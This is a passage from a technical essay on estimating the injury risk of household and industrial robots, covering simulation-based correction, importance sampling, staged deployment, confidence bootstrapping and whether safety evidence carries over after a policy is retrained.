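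Simulation did not help where the robot performed best. From the three easier positions, π0's real-world scores averaged 98%, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. A robot safe enough to sell would have even less variation in its record of dangerous failures.

The correction also assumes that the paired situations and the extra simulated ones come from the same population. The library objects only approximated the real ones. With four starting positions, the averages that Badithela and colleagues report give a corrected estimate of about 0.78 for π0, below its average real score of 0.825. The library objects may have been harder to handle.

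More detailed scoring can save more real trials than simulation does. Abuelsamen cites a sequential test that scores progress instead of success, which cuts real trials by about 45%. The test can establish a difference in 18 trials that would take 80 pass/fail trials.

### Reconstructed scenes and video models

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, applied the same correction in scenes scanned with a phone. They rebuilt each scene by Gaussian splatting, which represents it as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. Three sets of 20 real trials of π0.5, the successor to π0, gave success rates from 55% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. The correction reduced the standard deviation to 2.6 points and moved one estimate from 55% to 66%, close to the 65% from a larger real sample. For π0, the standard deviation fell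 from 5.8 points to 2.9.

Three sets are too few to establish such a large gain. The real and simulated outcomes differed in 19 of the 60 pairs for π0.5 and 15 of the 60 for π0. The differences therefore have a larger variance than the real outcomes (0.31 against 0.22 for π0.5, and 0.25 against 0.24 for π0). If those pairs are typical, the correction would probably not improve precision in new sets of 20.

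Other projects aim only to rank policies correctly. *PolaRiS* (2025) builds simulated scenes meant to reproduce the real-world order of policies and the approximate margins between them. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that simulation matched the real ranking in eight of nine comparisons, and treats this as a separate question from whether a given scene is reliable. Yang and colleagues found that results on RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks correlate with results on real-world benchmarks. A correct ranking helps a maker choose a policy, but a simulator could rank ten policies correctly while underestimating each one's failure rate by a factor of ten.

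A learned video model can replace a physics simulator. Given an image of a scene and the robot's actions, the model predicts the video frames that follow. Badithela and colleagues expect such models to make new scenes much quicker to set up, but note that they can hallucinate and that capturing real dynamics is still a major challenge. The paired correction would also work with video models if their predictions correlate well enough with real outcomes. Videos of accidents are rare, so a model trained mostly on cups that landed safely may predict a safe landing for a cup that would shatter.

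### Estimating the rate of rare failures

As in the RAND calculation, chance moves a count of x failures by about √x, so a relative error of 10% takes 100 failures. If a failure has probability p per run, the number of runs needed is

n = 100/p.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, a rate that would take about 280,000 runs to estimate. Injuries are much rarer. If a simulated task lasts three minutes, the American benchmark of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour is 5.75 × 10⁻⁷ per task. Estimating a rate that low takes about 174 million runs, or a year for 1,000 simulators running in real time. The same simulators would need about 690 years to estimate a rate as low as the American death rate.

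Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, then giving each result a lower weight to compensate. Let P(s) be the probability of situation s in ordinary use, q(s) its probability in the test, and F(s) the chance that the robot fails in it. Then

p = Σ P(s) × F(s) = Σ q(s) × [P(s)/q(s)] × F(s).

The right-hand side is an average over situations drawn from q, so the tester can estimate p by giving each failure the weight w = P(s)/q(s), adding up the weights and dividing by the number of runs.

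Suppose a household robot carries a hot pan past a toddler in one task in 1,000, scalds the child in one in 100 of those tasks, and is harmless otherwise. Its failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per task, so plain sampling takes 10 million runs. If half of the test runs involve the pan and the toddler, each of these runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 involve the pan and the toddler, and about 100 of these end in a scald. The estimate is

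(100 × 0.002)/20,000 = 10⁻⁵,

with the same 10% error from one five-hundredth of the runs.

Researchers first used this approach for cars. O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) used importance sampling in simulation to estimate how safe a self-driving policy was, and Feng and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to concentrate the testing of automated cars on dangerous situations. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also mentions work on aircraft collision avoidance and proposes a version of importance sampling with error limits that hold for a finite number of runs.

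He and colleagues have since applied importance sampling to robots. For Go2, a four-legged robot, they trained a model to predict which bumps and dips would make it fail, and used the predictions to choose the terrain as it walked in simulation. They estimated a failure rate of 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ per run before further training and 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ afterwards, using about 120,000 weighted runs for each version. Plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures of the original version in that many runs, while the weighted test produced at least 681. The estimates are not injury rates, because the failures included getting stuck and running out of time as well as falls and hard collisions.

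He and colleagues also ran 50 weighted trials in which a real robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. They estimated a failure rate of 3.7% for the improved policy, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. The weights were so unequal that the 50 trials had an effective sample size of about 12. They warn that choosing difficult situations for a real robot can cause more collisions and dropped objects. They kept people away from the arm and state that the results do not certify safety around people.

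### How a weighted estimate can go wrong

Importance sampling requires some idea of where the failures are. Every situation that occurs in use must have some chance of appearing in the test, and a very small chance may not be enough. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate regions of failure, in which a search can easily miss one and so underestimate the failure rate.

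In the toddler example, suppose the robot also scalds someone in one in a million of its other tasks. The true rate is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. In 99% of tests, none of the 10,000 runs of other tasks would contain such a scald. The estimate would be about 10⁻⁵, slightly too low, and nothing in the results would show that a failure had been missed. In the remaining 1%, one scald with a weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the true rate.

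Long tasks make the weights more extreme. When a tester chooses the conditions at every step, the weight of a run is the product, over all steps, of the conditions' probability in use divided by their probability in the test. If the conditions at each of forty steps are twice as likely in the test as in use, the run's weight is about one in a trillion, so a few runs with larger weights can determine the whole estimate.

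The natural probabilities P(s) are the robot's operational profile, so they have to come from logs of real use. Badithela and colleagues say that real-world testing remains the standard, even for cars, partly because the real mix of situations is hard to model.

### Searching for failures

A search for failures doesn't have to sample situations as often as they occur in the real world, because it aims to find cases that engineers can fix. Adaptive stress testing, developed for systems such as self-driving cars, trains a second program to find the most likely sequences of events that end in failure. Predictive red teaming forecasts whether a policy will succeed in a new setting without running it there. Badithela and colleagues report that when the method ranks environmental changes by how much they harm performance, its rankings correlate strongly with those from real-world tests.

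Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, searched for the conditions under which a pick-and-place program starts to fail. In 10,000 simulated runs with one robot arm, he varied eight factors evenly, including friction, weight and the number of obstacles. He then ran another 10,000 concentrated where the robot had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The program succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread runs and 63.9% of the concentrated ones. The robot and its program were the same in both sets, so the difference comes from where Kim chose to test. Neither figure predicts how often the robot would succeed in a factory. The search is still useful, because it found that slippery, heavy objects cause trouble, and an engineer can act on that. (Kim works for AgentAI, the company behind the system, and the program was a scripted one rather than a learned policy.)

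A tester with 1,000 simulated runs and 50 kinds of task could spread the runs evenly, giving each kind 20. Zhao and colleagues show that an even spread is better at finding the faults that matter than drawing tests at random from ordinary use, but only under certain conditions.

| Where the fault is | Chance of finding it with an even spread | Chance of finding it with tasks drawn from ordinary use |
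|---|---|---|
| In a kind that makes up 0.1% of use, causing failure in 1 in 10 of those tasks | 88% | 10% |
| In a kind that makes up 20% of use, causing failure in 1 in 100 of those tasks | 18% | 86% |

The common fault causes 20 times as many failures in use, yet the even spread would usually miss it. A maker with limited time should use both methods, particularly when a fault in a rare task could kill someone.

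### The limit from paired trials

Whatever the use, the link to the real robot depends on how often it fails where its simulated counterpart doesn't. Let r be the real rate of dangerous failure per task, s the simulated rate, and d the probability that the real robot fails dangerously in a task where the simulated one does not. Every real failure happens either in a task where the simulated robot also fails or in one where it doesn't, so

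r ≤ s + d.

Many simulated runs can nearly eliminate the uncertainty about s, but only paired trials provide direct evidence about d. If the robot never fails in reality after succeeding in simulation in n pairs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n on d. For 60 pairs the bound is 5%, even if the robot has completed a billion simulated tasks without hurting anyone.

Showing by paired trials alone that a robot injures people no more often than American workers are injured would take about 5.2 million pairs of three-minute tasks. The real-world tasks in those pairs would take 260,000 hours, the same as the test without a simulator, so simulation would not shorten the real-world testing. Any claim of a rate below 3/n from n pairs therefore rests on trust in the simulator rather than on the paired data.

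The correction for average performance can hide this problem, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In Xu and colleagues' 60 pairs of π0 trials, the robot succeeded 8 times where the simulation failed and failed 7 times where the simulation succeeded. The average success rates differed by less than 2 percentage points, although the outcomes disagreed in a quarter of the pairs. For a safety claim, the 7 failures that the simulation missed matter far more than the 8 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues call missed hazards catastrophic, while simulated failures that never happen on the road may be tolerable.

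They also give an example of checking a driving simulator against real data. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations, or 3.4%. After some improvements, the simulator produces 58 in 2,000, or 2.9%, which is close enough to pass the check. The assessor then runs 50,000 simulated situations and gets a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0%, but this narrow interval describes only the simulated car. The 500 real situations are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and more simulated runs do not narrow that range. When failures are very rare, the real sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that wrongly produces none will pass the check.

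Two newer statistical methods can make better use of a small number of real trials when estimating an average, but they still can't provide evidence about a kind of real failure that appears in none of the data. *X4Val* (2026) tightens real-world estimates using simulated results that testers haven't matched to particular real trials. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulators with confidence bounds that remain valid however often testers check the results.

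### Contact, soft objects and people

Trust in a simulator is easiest to justify where the physics is well understood, such as an arm moving through empty air. Many injuries involve contact, which is harder to simulate. Badithela and colleagues list contact physics and friction among the main sources of error. Even repeated real trials from the same starting position can end differently, because a policy may react to tiny changes in light or position. To predict the average score better, the team ran each simulated trial from 20 starting points within a 2 cm square and averaged the results. Averaging suits that purpose, but it can't predict which of the 20 positions would make a real robot drop a knife.

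Soft objects are also hard to simulate because they change shape when the robot touches them. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes simulating particular soft objects with models matched to how the real ones move. Results in simulation correlated strongly with real performance. This is good evidence that simulators can predict task success with soft objects, but it doesn't show how well they would predict boiling water sloshing out of a pan or the pressure of a gripper on a child's arm.

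Human behaviour is even harder to simulate accurately. People move differently when a robot is present, and a toddler may treat the robot's arm as a toy. A tester can place a cup in the same position in the kitchen and in the simulator, but can't make a real toddler repeat what a simulated one did. Paired trials with people are therefore only approximate, and the dangerous ones would be unethical. A simulator whose people are cautious and predictable would produce a low injury rate even if the robot were unsafe.

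Results can also change greatly from one simulator to another. Kim fine-tuned NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, a general-purpose policy, on a standard set of simulated tasks, and it then succeeded on them 97.65% of the time. It failed every time in the 68 industrial scenarios of his own simulator. Kim attributes this to the change of simulator, though the scenarios seem to have differed as well. Either way, a high score in one simulator may show little about how a policy will perform in another, let alone in a real kitchen.

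### Validating a simulator by component and by hazard

The best reply to the 3/n limit is that a maker can test each simulator component that matters for a hazard separately, and can do so under dangerous conditions that whole-task trials would rarely produce. Zhao and colleagues argue that proving a simulator faithful takes evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development, as well as matching results.

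Take the hazard of an arm crushing a hand. The simulator has to get several things right, including how quickly the camera detects the hand, how far the arm travels while braking and how hard it presses on contact. Suppose a hand gets in the way once in 10,000 tasks, and the arm stops in time as long as the simulated braking distance is correct to within 20 mm. A test rig performs 3,000 emergency stops with a range of speeds and loads, and the error never exceeds 20 mm. By the rule of three, larger errors then occur in fewer than one stop in 1,000. The rate of crushed hands from errors in the braking model is at most

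(1/10,000) × (1/1,000) = 10⁻⁷ per task,

below the injury benchmark of 5.75 × 10⁻⁷. Paired trials of ordinary tasks would have to include about 30 million tasks to contain as many stops.

The size of the errors is further evidence. If the largest error in 3,000 stops is 4 mm, the 20 mm margin is much more reassuring than if several errors reached 19 mm. As with collision forces, though, large errors may have causes that small ones don't, such as a worn brake.

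The calculation covers only one component and one hazard. The camera and the contact model need their own tests, and the failure rates for all the components and hazards have to be added together. The parts may also interact, for example if a heavy load both slows the braking and blocks the camera's view. The figure of one hand in 10,000 tasks has to come from real use, not from the simulator. Even so, this approach can support claims of lower failure rates than paired trials of whole tasks can, because its evidence comes from thousands of real stops instead of from agreement in ordinary tasks where nothing went wrong.

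Simulation, like a safety function, works only for hazards that someone has thought to include. The failure categories in *ROBOGATE* are missed grasps, dropped objects, collisions and running out of time. If a simulated robot left a blanket on a heater, none of these would apply, and the run would count as a success.

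## Staged deployment as a source of evidence

Robots working in real homes and warehouses tend to reveal hazards that nobody has thought to simulate. So only large-scale use can show that robots rarely injure people, but regulators have good reason to forbid large-scale use until someone has shown this. Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe the same problem for cars in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Developers can't justify deploying the cars because of uncertainty that they can resolve only through deployment.

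Staged deployment means releasing robots in steps of limited size and starting each step only when the record so far supports it. It limits the chance of harm in the next stage instead of requiring proof of the long-run rate, which would itself require deployment. A robot that injures someone once in 10,000 hours is almost nine times worse than the American benchmark of one in 87,000, but it has only a 1% chance of injuring anyone in a 100-hour stage. A short stage can therefore be acceptable even for a robot that is unfit for general sale.

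### Starting from ignorance

If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, a fleet with t clean hours behind it has a chance of t/(t + s) of completing another s hours without a failure. To keep the chance of a failure to 10%,

t/(t + s) ≥ 0.9, so s ≤ t/9.

Suppose nobody died during the 65,000 hours that Agility claims for its robots. The next stage could then add about 7,200 hours. Each stage multiplies the total by at most 10/9, so reaching the 200 million hours needed to show that robots match the death rate of American workers takes

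ln(200,000,000/65,000)/ln(10/9) ≈ 76 stages.

If each stage lasts a month and each robot works 5,000 hours a year, the first stage needs 17 robots, the last needs about 48,000, and the programme takes just over six years.

With a 10% limit on the risk of each stage, the risk of the whole programme is still much higher than 10%. Under the same assumption of ignorance, the chance of completing all 76 stages without a death is 65,000 divided by 200 million, or about one in 3,000. Smaller stages don't improve this chance. A 1% limit would increase the number of stages to about 800, and the chance of completing them all would be the same.

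Deploying robots in stages lets the maker stop before many people are harmed. Suppose the robots kill someone once in a million hours on average. If the maker put 48,000 of them to work at once, it would expect 20 deaths in the first month. If it instead increased the fleet's cumulative operating hours by a ninth each month, it would expect the first death after about a million hours, when the fleet was adding only about 100,000 hours a month. If the maker then took a month to react, it would expect about 0.1 further deaths.

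A fleet with no record can't use this rule, because a ninth of zero is zero. Hours collected behind a barrier hardly count towards a record of work near people.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Evidence from before the first stage can justify faster growth. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much faster. The assessor states in advance only a confidence θ that the system has no fault that could cause an accident, and so has a failure rate of zero. As in the conservative calculation for a long-run rate, the method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence.

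The worst case puts all the remaining doubt on a single failure rate. Let x be the chance that a system with that rate would have survived the record so far. The chance that the fleet survives k times as much operation again is then

[θ + (1 − θ)xᵏ⁺¹] / [θ + (1 − θ)x].

The risk of failure in the next stage is highest when x is between the extremes, because a faulty system with x close to 1 will probably survive that stage too, and the record has almost ruled out one with x close to 0. With θ at 80% and k at 3, the riskiest x is about 0.61, which gives about a 90% chance of a stage without failures. The fleet may therefore add three times its past hours instead of a ninth of them.

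The confidence figures in this table come from Bishop and colleagues, for a 10% limit on the chance of an accident in each stage:

| Prior confidence that the failure rate is zero | Hours the next stage may add | Stages from 65,000 to 200 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | half the past hours | 20 |
| 67% | as many as the past hours | 12 |
| 80% | 3 times the past hours | 6 |
| 86% | 10 times the past hours | 4 |

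If θ is the prior probability that the robot is free of dangerous faults, the chance of a clean programme is at least θ, however long the programme runs. With θ at 80%, that chance is at least 80%, compared with one in 3,000 when starting from ignorance. That prior belief accounts for the whole difference.

Bishop and colleagues find such a belief plausible for a simple emergency-braking monitor on a mine truck, but not for a car sold to the public. A household robot is more like the car. They also give examples of expensive, carefully checked systems that proved unreliable. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

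For a complex system, the assessor can instead be confident that the failure rate is very low, as long as the next stage is short enough that a failure at that rate is unlikely. In one example, the assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million km. A single test car drives 10,000 km in the first month without an accident, which supports using three cars in the second month and then nine in the third. The fleet has then completed 13 car-months, which support another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. Ignoring the claimed accident rate is a reasonable approximation for about the first 100 car-months, over which the chance of an accident at that rate is only 1%.

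The approximation fails well before a robot fleet reaches 200 million hours. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the robots' death rate is no higher than the benchmark of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the first stage adds three times Agility's hours, or 195,000, the total reaches 260,000, and a fleet at the benchmark rate has a 0.3% chance of killing someone during that stage. The third stage adds 3.1 million hours, and the chance rises to almost 5%, about half of the allowance. To keep this chance below 1% all the way to 200 million hours, the assessor would need 80% confidence in a death rate no higher than 1/300 of the benchmark. Bootstrapping avoids the circularity in the early stages, but the later ones again need a prior that is very hard to justify. Bishop and colleagues suggest that makers could strengthen the prior through simulation and verification while the fleet operates, but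 they leave open how much this would help.

Before there is any operating record, the method guarantees only that the chance of a stage without failures is at least θ, the assessor's starting confidence. An assessor who starts at 80% therefore can't meet a 90% requirement in the first hours without other protection for the people nearby.

### How a growing fleet uses up its allowance

A fleet of constant size with k = 3 can follow one clean year with three more. A growing fleet uses up the same number of hours sooner. If a factory adds robots at a steady rate, total hours grow with the square of time, so the supported period h after t years satisfies

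(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², which gives h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

For k = 3, a clean year supports only one more year. (An earlier version of the work, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), gives a multiple of 3.58 for k = 10; the formula and the 2022 version give 2.32.)

A jump in production shortens the period further. 1X (2026), which makes the household robot NEO, says its California factory can build 10,000 robots a year and plans to reach more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. Suppose 1X delivered robots at the lower rate for a year without an accident, then increased production tenfold. With k = 3, the supported period would drop from 12 months to about five and a half.

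Like calculations from test miles, these require a constant failure rate and future work that resembles past work. A software update between stages can change the failure rate. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and note that a single test car can't sample every region where the fleet will later operate.

One accident removes all of this confidence, because a system with a failure rate of zero can't have one. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If the target is one accident in 100 million km, an accident in the first 100,000 km is a very strong warning. But even a car that exactly meets the target has a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million km, and the method can't yet distinguish such a car from a worse one.

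### What each approach requires before release

Koopman and Wagner propose a decision rule called positive trust balance. Under this rule, a developer may release a car whose expected risk is acceptable, even if the margin of error still includes unacceptable risks, provided the developer commits to reducing the uncertainty afterwards. The rule has four parts: as much validation as practicable, rigorous engineering, feedback from operation, and a strong safety culture.

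Validation alone leaves much uncertainty because the road data behind it can miss rare hazards. Suppose a campaign simulates 10 billion miles, based on 100 million miles of road data, and is checked against 10 million miles of road tests. If there are 50 kinds of hazard that each occur once in 100 million miles, about 18 of them would be missing from the road data on average, and a car would meet one of those 18 about every 5.4 million miles.

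Because of hazards like these, Koopman and Wagner want developers to respond to every incident, including near misses, instead of waiting for a clear trend in crashes before issuing a recall. They reject the argument that a developer can release a poor product because later updates will fix it.

Kalra and Paddock place more of the responsibility on public bodies. They call for pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability. They also want adaptive regulation, meaning rules designed from the outset to produce new knowledge and to change in response to scheduled reviews of it, for example by safety review boards.

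| Approach | What it requires before the first stage | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from ignorance | A clean record from similar conditions | Clean hours, with growth of at most a ninth |
| Confidence bootstrapping | A defensible confidence that dangerous faults are absent or negligible | Clean hours, with growth set by that confidence |
| Positive trust balance | Practicable validation, sound engineering, an acceptable expected risk and a system for feedback | Feedback that reduces the uncertainty |
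| Pilots with adaptive regulation | Other evidence of safety, agreement on liability and a schedule of reviews | A decision by the regulator at each review |

Positive trust balance requires the most work before release but sets no numerical limit, so two careful regulators could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. Bootstrapping gives a number, but its reliability depends on how well the value of θ is supported. The approaches work better together, because validation and sound engineering can support a value for θ, bootstrapping can use that value to calculate a maximum stage size, and a review board can decide whether the stage went well enough to continue.

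### What a stage has to specify

"A pilot in 200 homes" is too vague to limit anyone's risk. The maker also has to specify the robot's tasks, the people near it, the data it will record and the events that stop expansion. A stage for a household robot might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Tidying, laundry and fetching; no cooking, knives or lifting people |
| Places | 200 homes without stairs, with bathrooms off limits |
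| People exposed | Adults who have agreed in writing; the robot parks itself when visitors arrive |
| Size | 20 hours a week in each home for 13 weeks, or 52,000 hours |
| Record | Task, people in reach, who controls the robot, software version, contact forces, near misses and every intervention |
| Pause | Any injury that needs medical treatment, or a second harmful contact |
| Expansion | At most one harmful contact by the end, confirmed by an outside board |

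With one harmful contact, the 95% upper bound is 4.74/52,000, or one in about 11,000 hours, which is low enough to show that harmful contacts happen less than once in 10,000 hours. With two, the bound is one in about 8,300 hours and the stage fails. If the assessor has 80% prior confidence and applies the 10% limit to injuries, the maker needs about 17,000 injury-free hours of similar work before starting.

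BMW's 2025 trial of Figure's robots was a tightly limited stage, with two robots and one task. Figure aimed for correct placement in more than 99% of cycles. According to heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*, heat made the robot's forearm unreliable during the trial, and Figure redesigned the connection between the main computer and the wrist. BMW Group concludes that humanoids can safely perform precise, repeatable work in real production. If there were no dangerous failures in the trial's 1,250 hours, the rule that starts from ignorance would allow about 140 more hours of the same work.

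1X also limits what its NEO robot does and where it goes. The company sent its first factory-built robots to its laboratory and to internal home testing before shipping any to customers. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that cooking is blocked at first and that owners can mark rooms the robot must not enter. According to The Robot Report, NEO will open doors, fetch things and turn off lights on its first day.

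However, the step from internal testing to customers could be very large. 1X says it sold more than 10,000 robots in five days. If 10,000 robots each worked ten hours a week, they would accumulate 100,000 hours in their first week, more than Agility claims for its entire record. With no prior knowledge of the failure rate, limiting the chance of at least one failure in that week to 10% would require 900,000 failure-free hours beforehand.

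Figure's tests in 30 unfamiliar homes were much smaller. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the company used a fixed version of its system for each task, which makes the results easier to interpret. The number of homes matters as well as the number of hours, because one home may have a hazard that the others lack. If the 30 homes were a random sample and nothing dangerous happened in any of them, the 95% confidence limit would still allow up to 9.5% of homes to have a feature that would make the robot dangerous during such a visit.

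### Looking at the record more than once

A maker that checks its record every week, and expands as soon as the result is good enough, gives a bad robot several chances to pass. Suppose it expands once the 95% upper bound falls below the limit, and keeps operating after a failure to see whether the bound will fall later. A robot exactly at the limit should pass 5% of the time. Its actual chance depends on how many failures the maker tolerates:

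| Failures tolerated | Chance that a robot at the limit passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| Up to 1 | 7.6% |
| Up to 2 | 9.4% |
| Up to 3 | 10.8% |

With no maximum, the robot is certain to pass eventually.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% chance of error among the opportunities to pass. With four opportunities at 1.25% each, the multiplier for a record without failures rises from 3.0 to 4.4. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours, the maker then needs about 44,000 hours without a failure instead of 30,000. Snyder and colleagues' sequential test for comparing policies divides the chance of error more efficiently.

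Restarting the count has a similar effect. If a maker announces a fix after each failure and begins a new 30,000-hour test, a robot whose failure rate stays at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. The stage limits from bootstrapping need no correction for repeated looks, because a Bayesian conclusion from a given record doesn't depend on how often someone checked it. But the record has to include failures from before the restart unless the fix worked.

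### Failures that supervisors hide

Early stages usually have a person ready to take over, either beside the robot or through a remote connection. As in laboratory trials, this protects people but keeps some failures out of the record. If supervisors prevent a fraction c of the injuries, T supervised hours without an injury give a 95% upper bound on the unsupervised rate of

3/((1 − c)T).

If supervisors prevent 95% of the injuries a robot would otherwise cause, 10,000 supervised hours without an injury are only as much evidence of the robot's safety as 500 unsupervised hours without one. An injury-free record is weaker evidence about the robot when supervisors prevent more of the injuries.

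The fraction c is hard to measure, so the maker has to examine each intervention. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers of automated cars analyse what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. The same analysis for a robot requires predicting what a startled person would have done next, which is harder than projecting a car's path. A supervisor can hide fewer of the robot's mistakes by letting harmless ones happen, such as a dropped towel, and stepping in only when someone could get hurt.

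Deployment provides even less evidence about a robot's learned policy when a person controls the robot remotely. Fortune (2025) reports that NEO sometimes falls over and that it did none of the tasks in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test autonomously. According to Smartmania, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, with a remote operator controlling it throughout. The near-fall is evidence about the robot's balance and remote controls, but the test provides none about how the learned policy behaves near people.

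Removing the supervisor should therefore count as a new stage, even if the robot does the same work in the same place. If a fleet has a million supervised hours and 1,000 unsupervised ones, only the 1,000 are direct evidence for the next unsupervised stage. The fleet may add 111 hours under the rule that starts from ignorance.

### Consent, easy stages and commercial pressure

People near the robot may never have agreed to take part. The product-liability lawyer in the article republished by Mondaq raises this problem for guests' privacy, and it applies equally to their safety. Owners of NEO schedule each remote session and let the operator in, but they are consenting to a stranger seeing the home, not to the risk that the robot will fall on a visiting child. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, described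 the first shipments as an experimental process in which customers help the robots learn. Buyers can accept those terms for themselves, but their visitors haven't agreed to them.

A maker can reduce the problem of consent by starting with informed adults and keeping the robot away from visitors. Employees' homes are convenient for early trials, but some employees may find it hard to refuse, and their families did not choose to work for the company. When cars are tested on public roads, a public authority accepts a limited risk on behalf of pedestrians, who are not asked individually. That is a reason to have a public authority approve the stages of robot deployment too. The lawyer writes, however, that the United States has no coherent regulatory framework for robots in homes.

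These protections also make early stages easier than ordinary use, because they exclude children, visitors and hot pans. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who lists children, pets, clutter and changing light among the hazards that factories lack.

The best reply is to apply the growth limit separately to each important condition. If a child was nearby for 650 of a fleet's 65,000 clean hours, the next stage may include only about 72 more such hours, regardless of how many hours it adds with only adults nearby. If several conditions are new, they must share the 10% allowance. This slows expansion into the riskiest settings, and it works only if the maker records who was near the robot.

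Commercial pressure may lead a company to ignore its stopping rule. Koetsier reports that Agility, Boston Dynamics and 1X are collecting large pre-orders while safety standards for humanoids working without fences remain unfinished. A company with thousands of customers waiting has a strong incentive to explain away a second harmful contact. Bishop and colleagues mention an opposing incentive, since an early accident could put the public off a new model and waste the money spent developing it. That gives a company a reason to prevent accidents that make the news, but little reason to act on near misses that nobody outside the company hears about.

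A robot maker is more likely to follow its stopping rule under this pressure if it publishes the rule before the stage begins and an outside board has the power to enforce it. The rule should also have few triggers. If a company monitors 20 independent warning signs, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good robot has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Managers who have overridden several false alarms may well override a real alarm too.

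## Carrying evidence over to a retrained robot

A maker that has taken a robot through several stages will usually want to retrain it on data from those stages. The retrained robot has the same arms, name and serial number, but a different learned policy chooses its movements. The maker then has to decide whether the hours the robot ran without failure under the old policy still count as evidence about the new one.

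Whether evidence from before retraining still applies depends on the hazard. A motor too weak to break a finger stays too weak after an update, so the evidence about crushing still holds. Whether the robot leaves a blanket on a heater depends on its policy, so a record collected under the old policy may not apply to the new one.

### Why retraining is not a local repair

An engineer who adds a rule about bottles to ordinary software normally changes what the program does with bottles and little else. Retraining has no such boundary, because a network uses the same weights in every situation. Let f(x) be its output in situation x, and suppose a training step moves its output in another situation x′ towards a target y. To a first approximation, the output in x changes by

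Δf(x) ≈ η × (y − f(x′)) × ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where η is the size of the step and ∇f lists how strongly each weight affects the output. The change is zero only if the last product is zero, which rarely happens when the two situations depend on the same weights. A lesson about folding towels can therefore alter how the robot holds a knife.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses "churn" for such changes in situations outside the current training examples. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that when a program was learning Atari video games, a single training step typically changed its preferred move in about 10% of all game states. Many of those changes may have been between moves of nearly equal value, and the result may not hold for robots.

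In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on five tasks and tested it on real robot arms. They scored each task out of 100, with credit for completed steps.

| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 86.9 |
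| One task after another | 20 | 0 | 20 | 31.4 |
| One after another, with old examples mixed in | 100 | 95 | 100 | 97.2 |
| All five tasks together | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 82.6 |

Simulations show similar losses. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), training only on new tasks cut the success rate on earlier tasks from 90.8% to 16.6%, and to zero on six of them. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports an average loss of 76.8 percentage points.

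Mixing in old examples prevents most of this. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested two large policies in simulation. When the training included a fifth of the old data, success on earlier tasks rose by about 2 points on average for one policy and fell by about 3 for the other. Without old data, success fell by 56 to 76 points. A competent maker would mix in old data, so drops that large are possible after retraining but not typical.

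All these experiments measure task success, though, and old examples protect mainly the behaviour they contain. If the robot used to keep hot pans away from toddlers without being trained to, there may be no example of this to mix in. General knowledge can also be lost. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) found that training a vision-language model on robot data alone cut its score on a test of visual understanding from 88.87% to 0.04%. Adding an equal amount of general data did not prevent the loss. A score that low may mean that the model stopped giving usable answers rather than that it lost its visual understanding. Either way, a safety argument that relied on the model's ability to recognise a bottle of bleach would need new evidence.

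### If no evidence carries over

The strictest policy restarts the count at every update. Suppose 1,000 robots each work 100 hours a week and the maker releases a new version every four weeks. Each version gathers 400,000 hours. Even if nobody gets hurt, the 95% upper bound is 3/400,000, or 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and no version can ever get below it. For N robots that work h hours a week, with w weeks between releases, the lowest attainable bound is

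3/(N × h × w).

The table compares this limit with the American benchmarks for recordable injuries and deaths at work.

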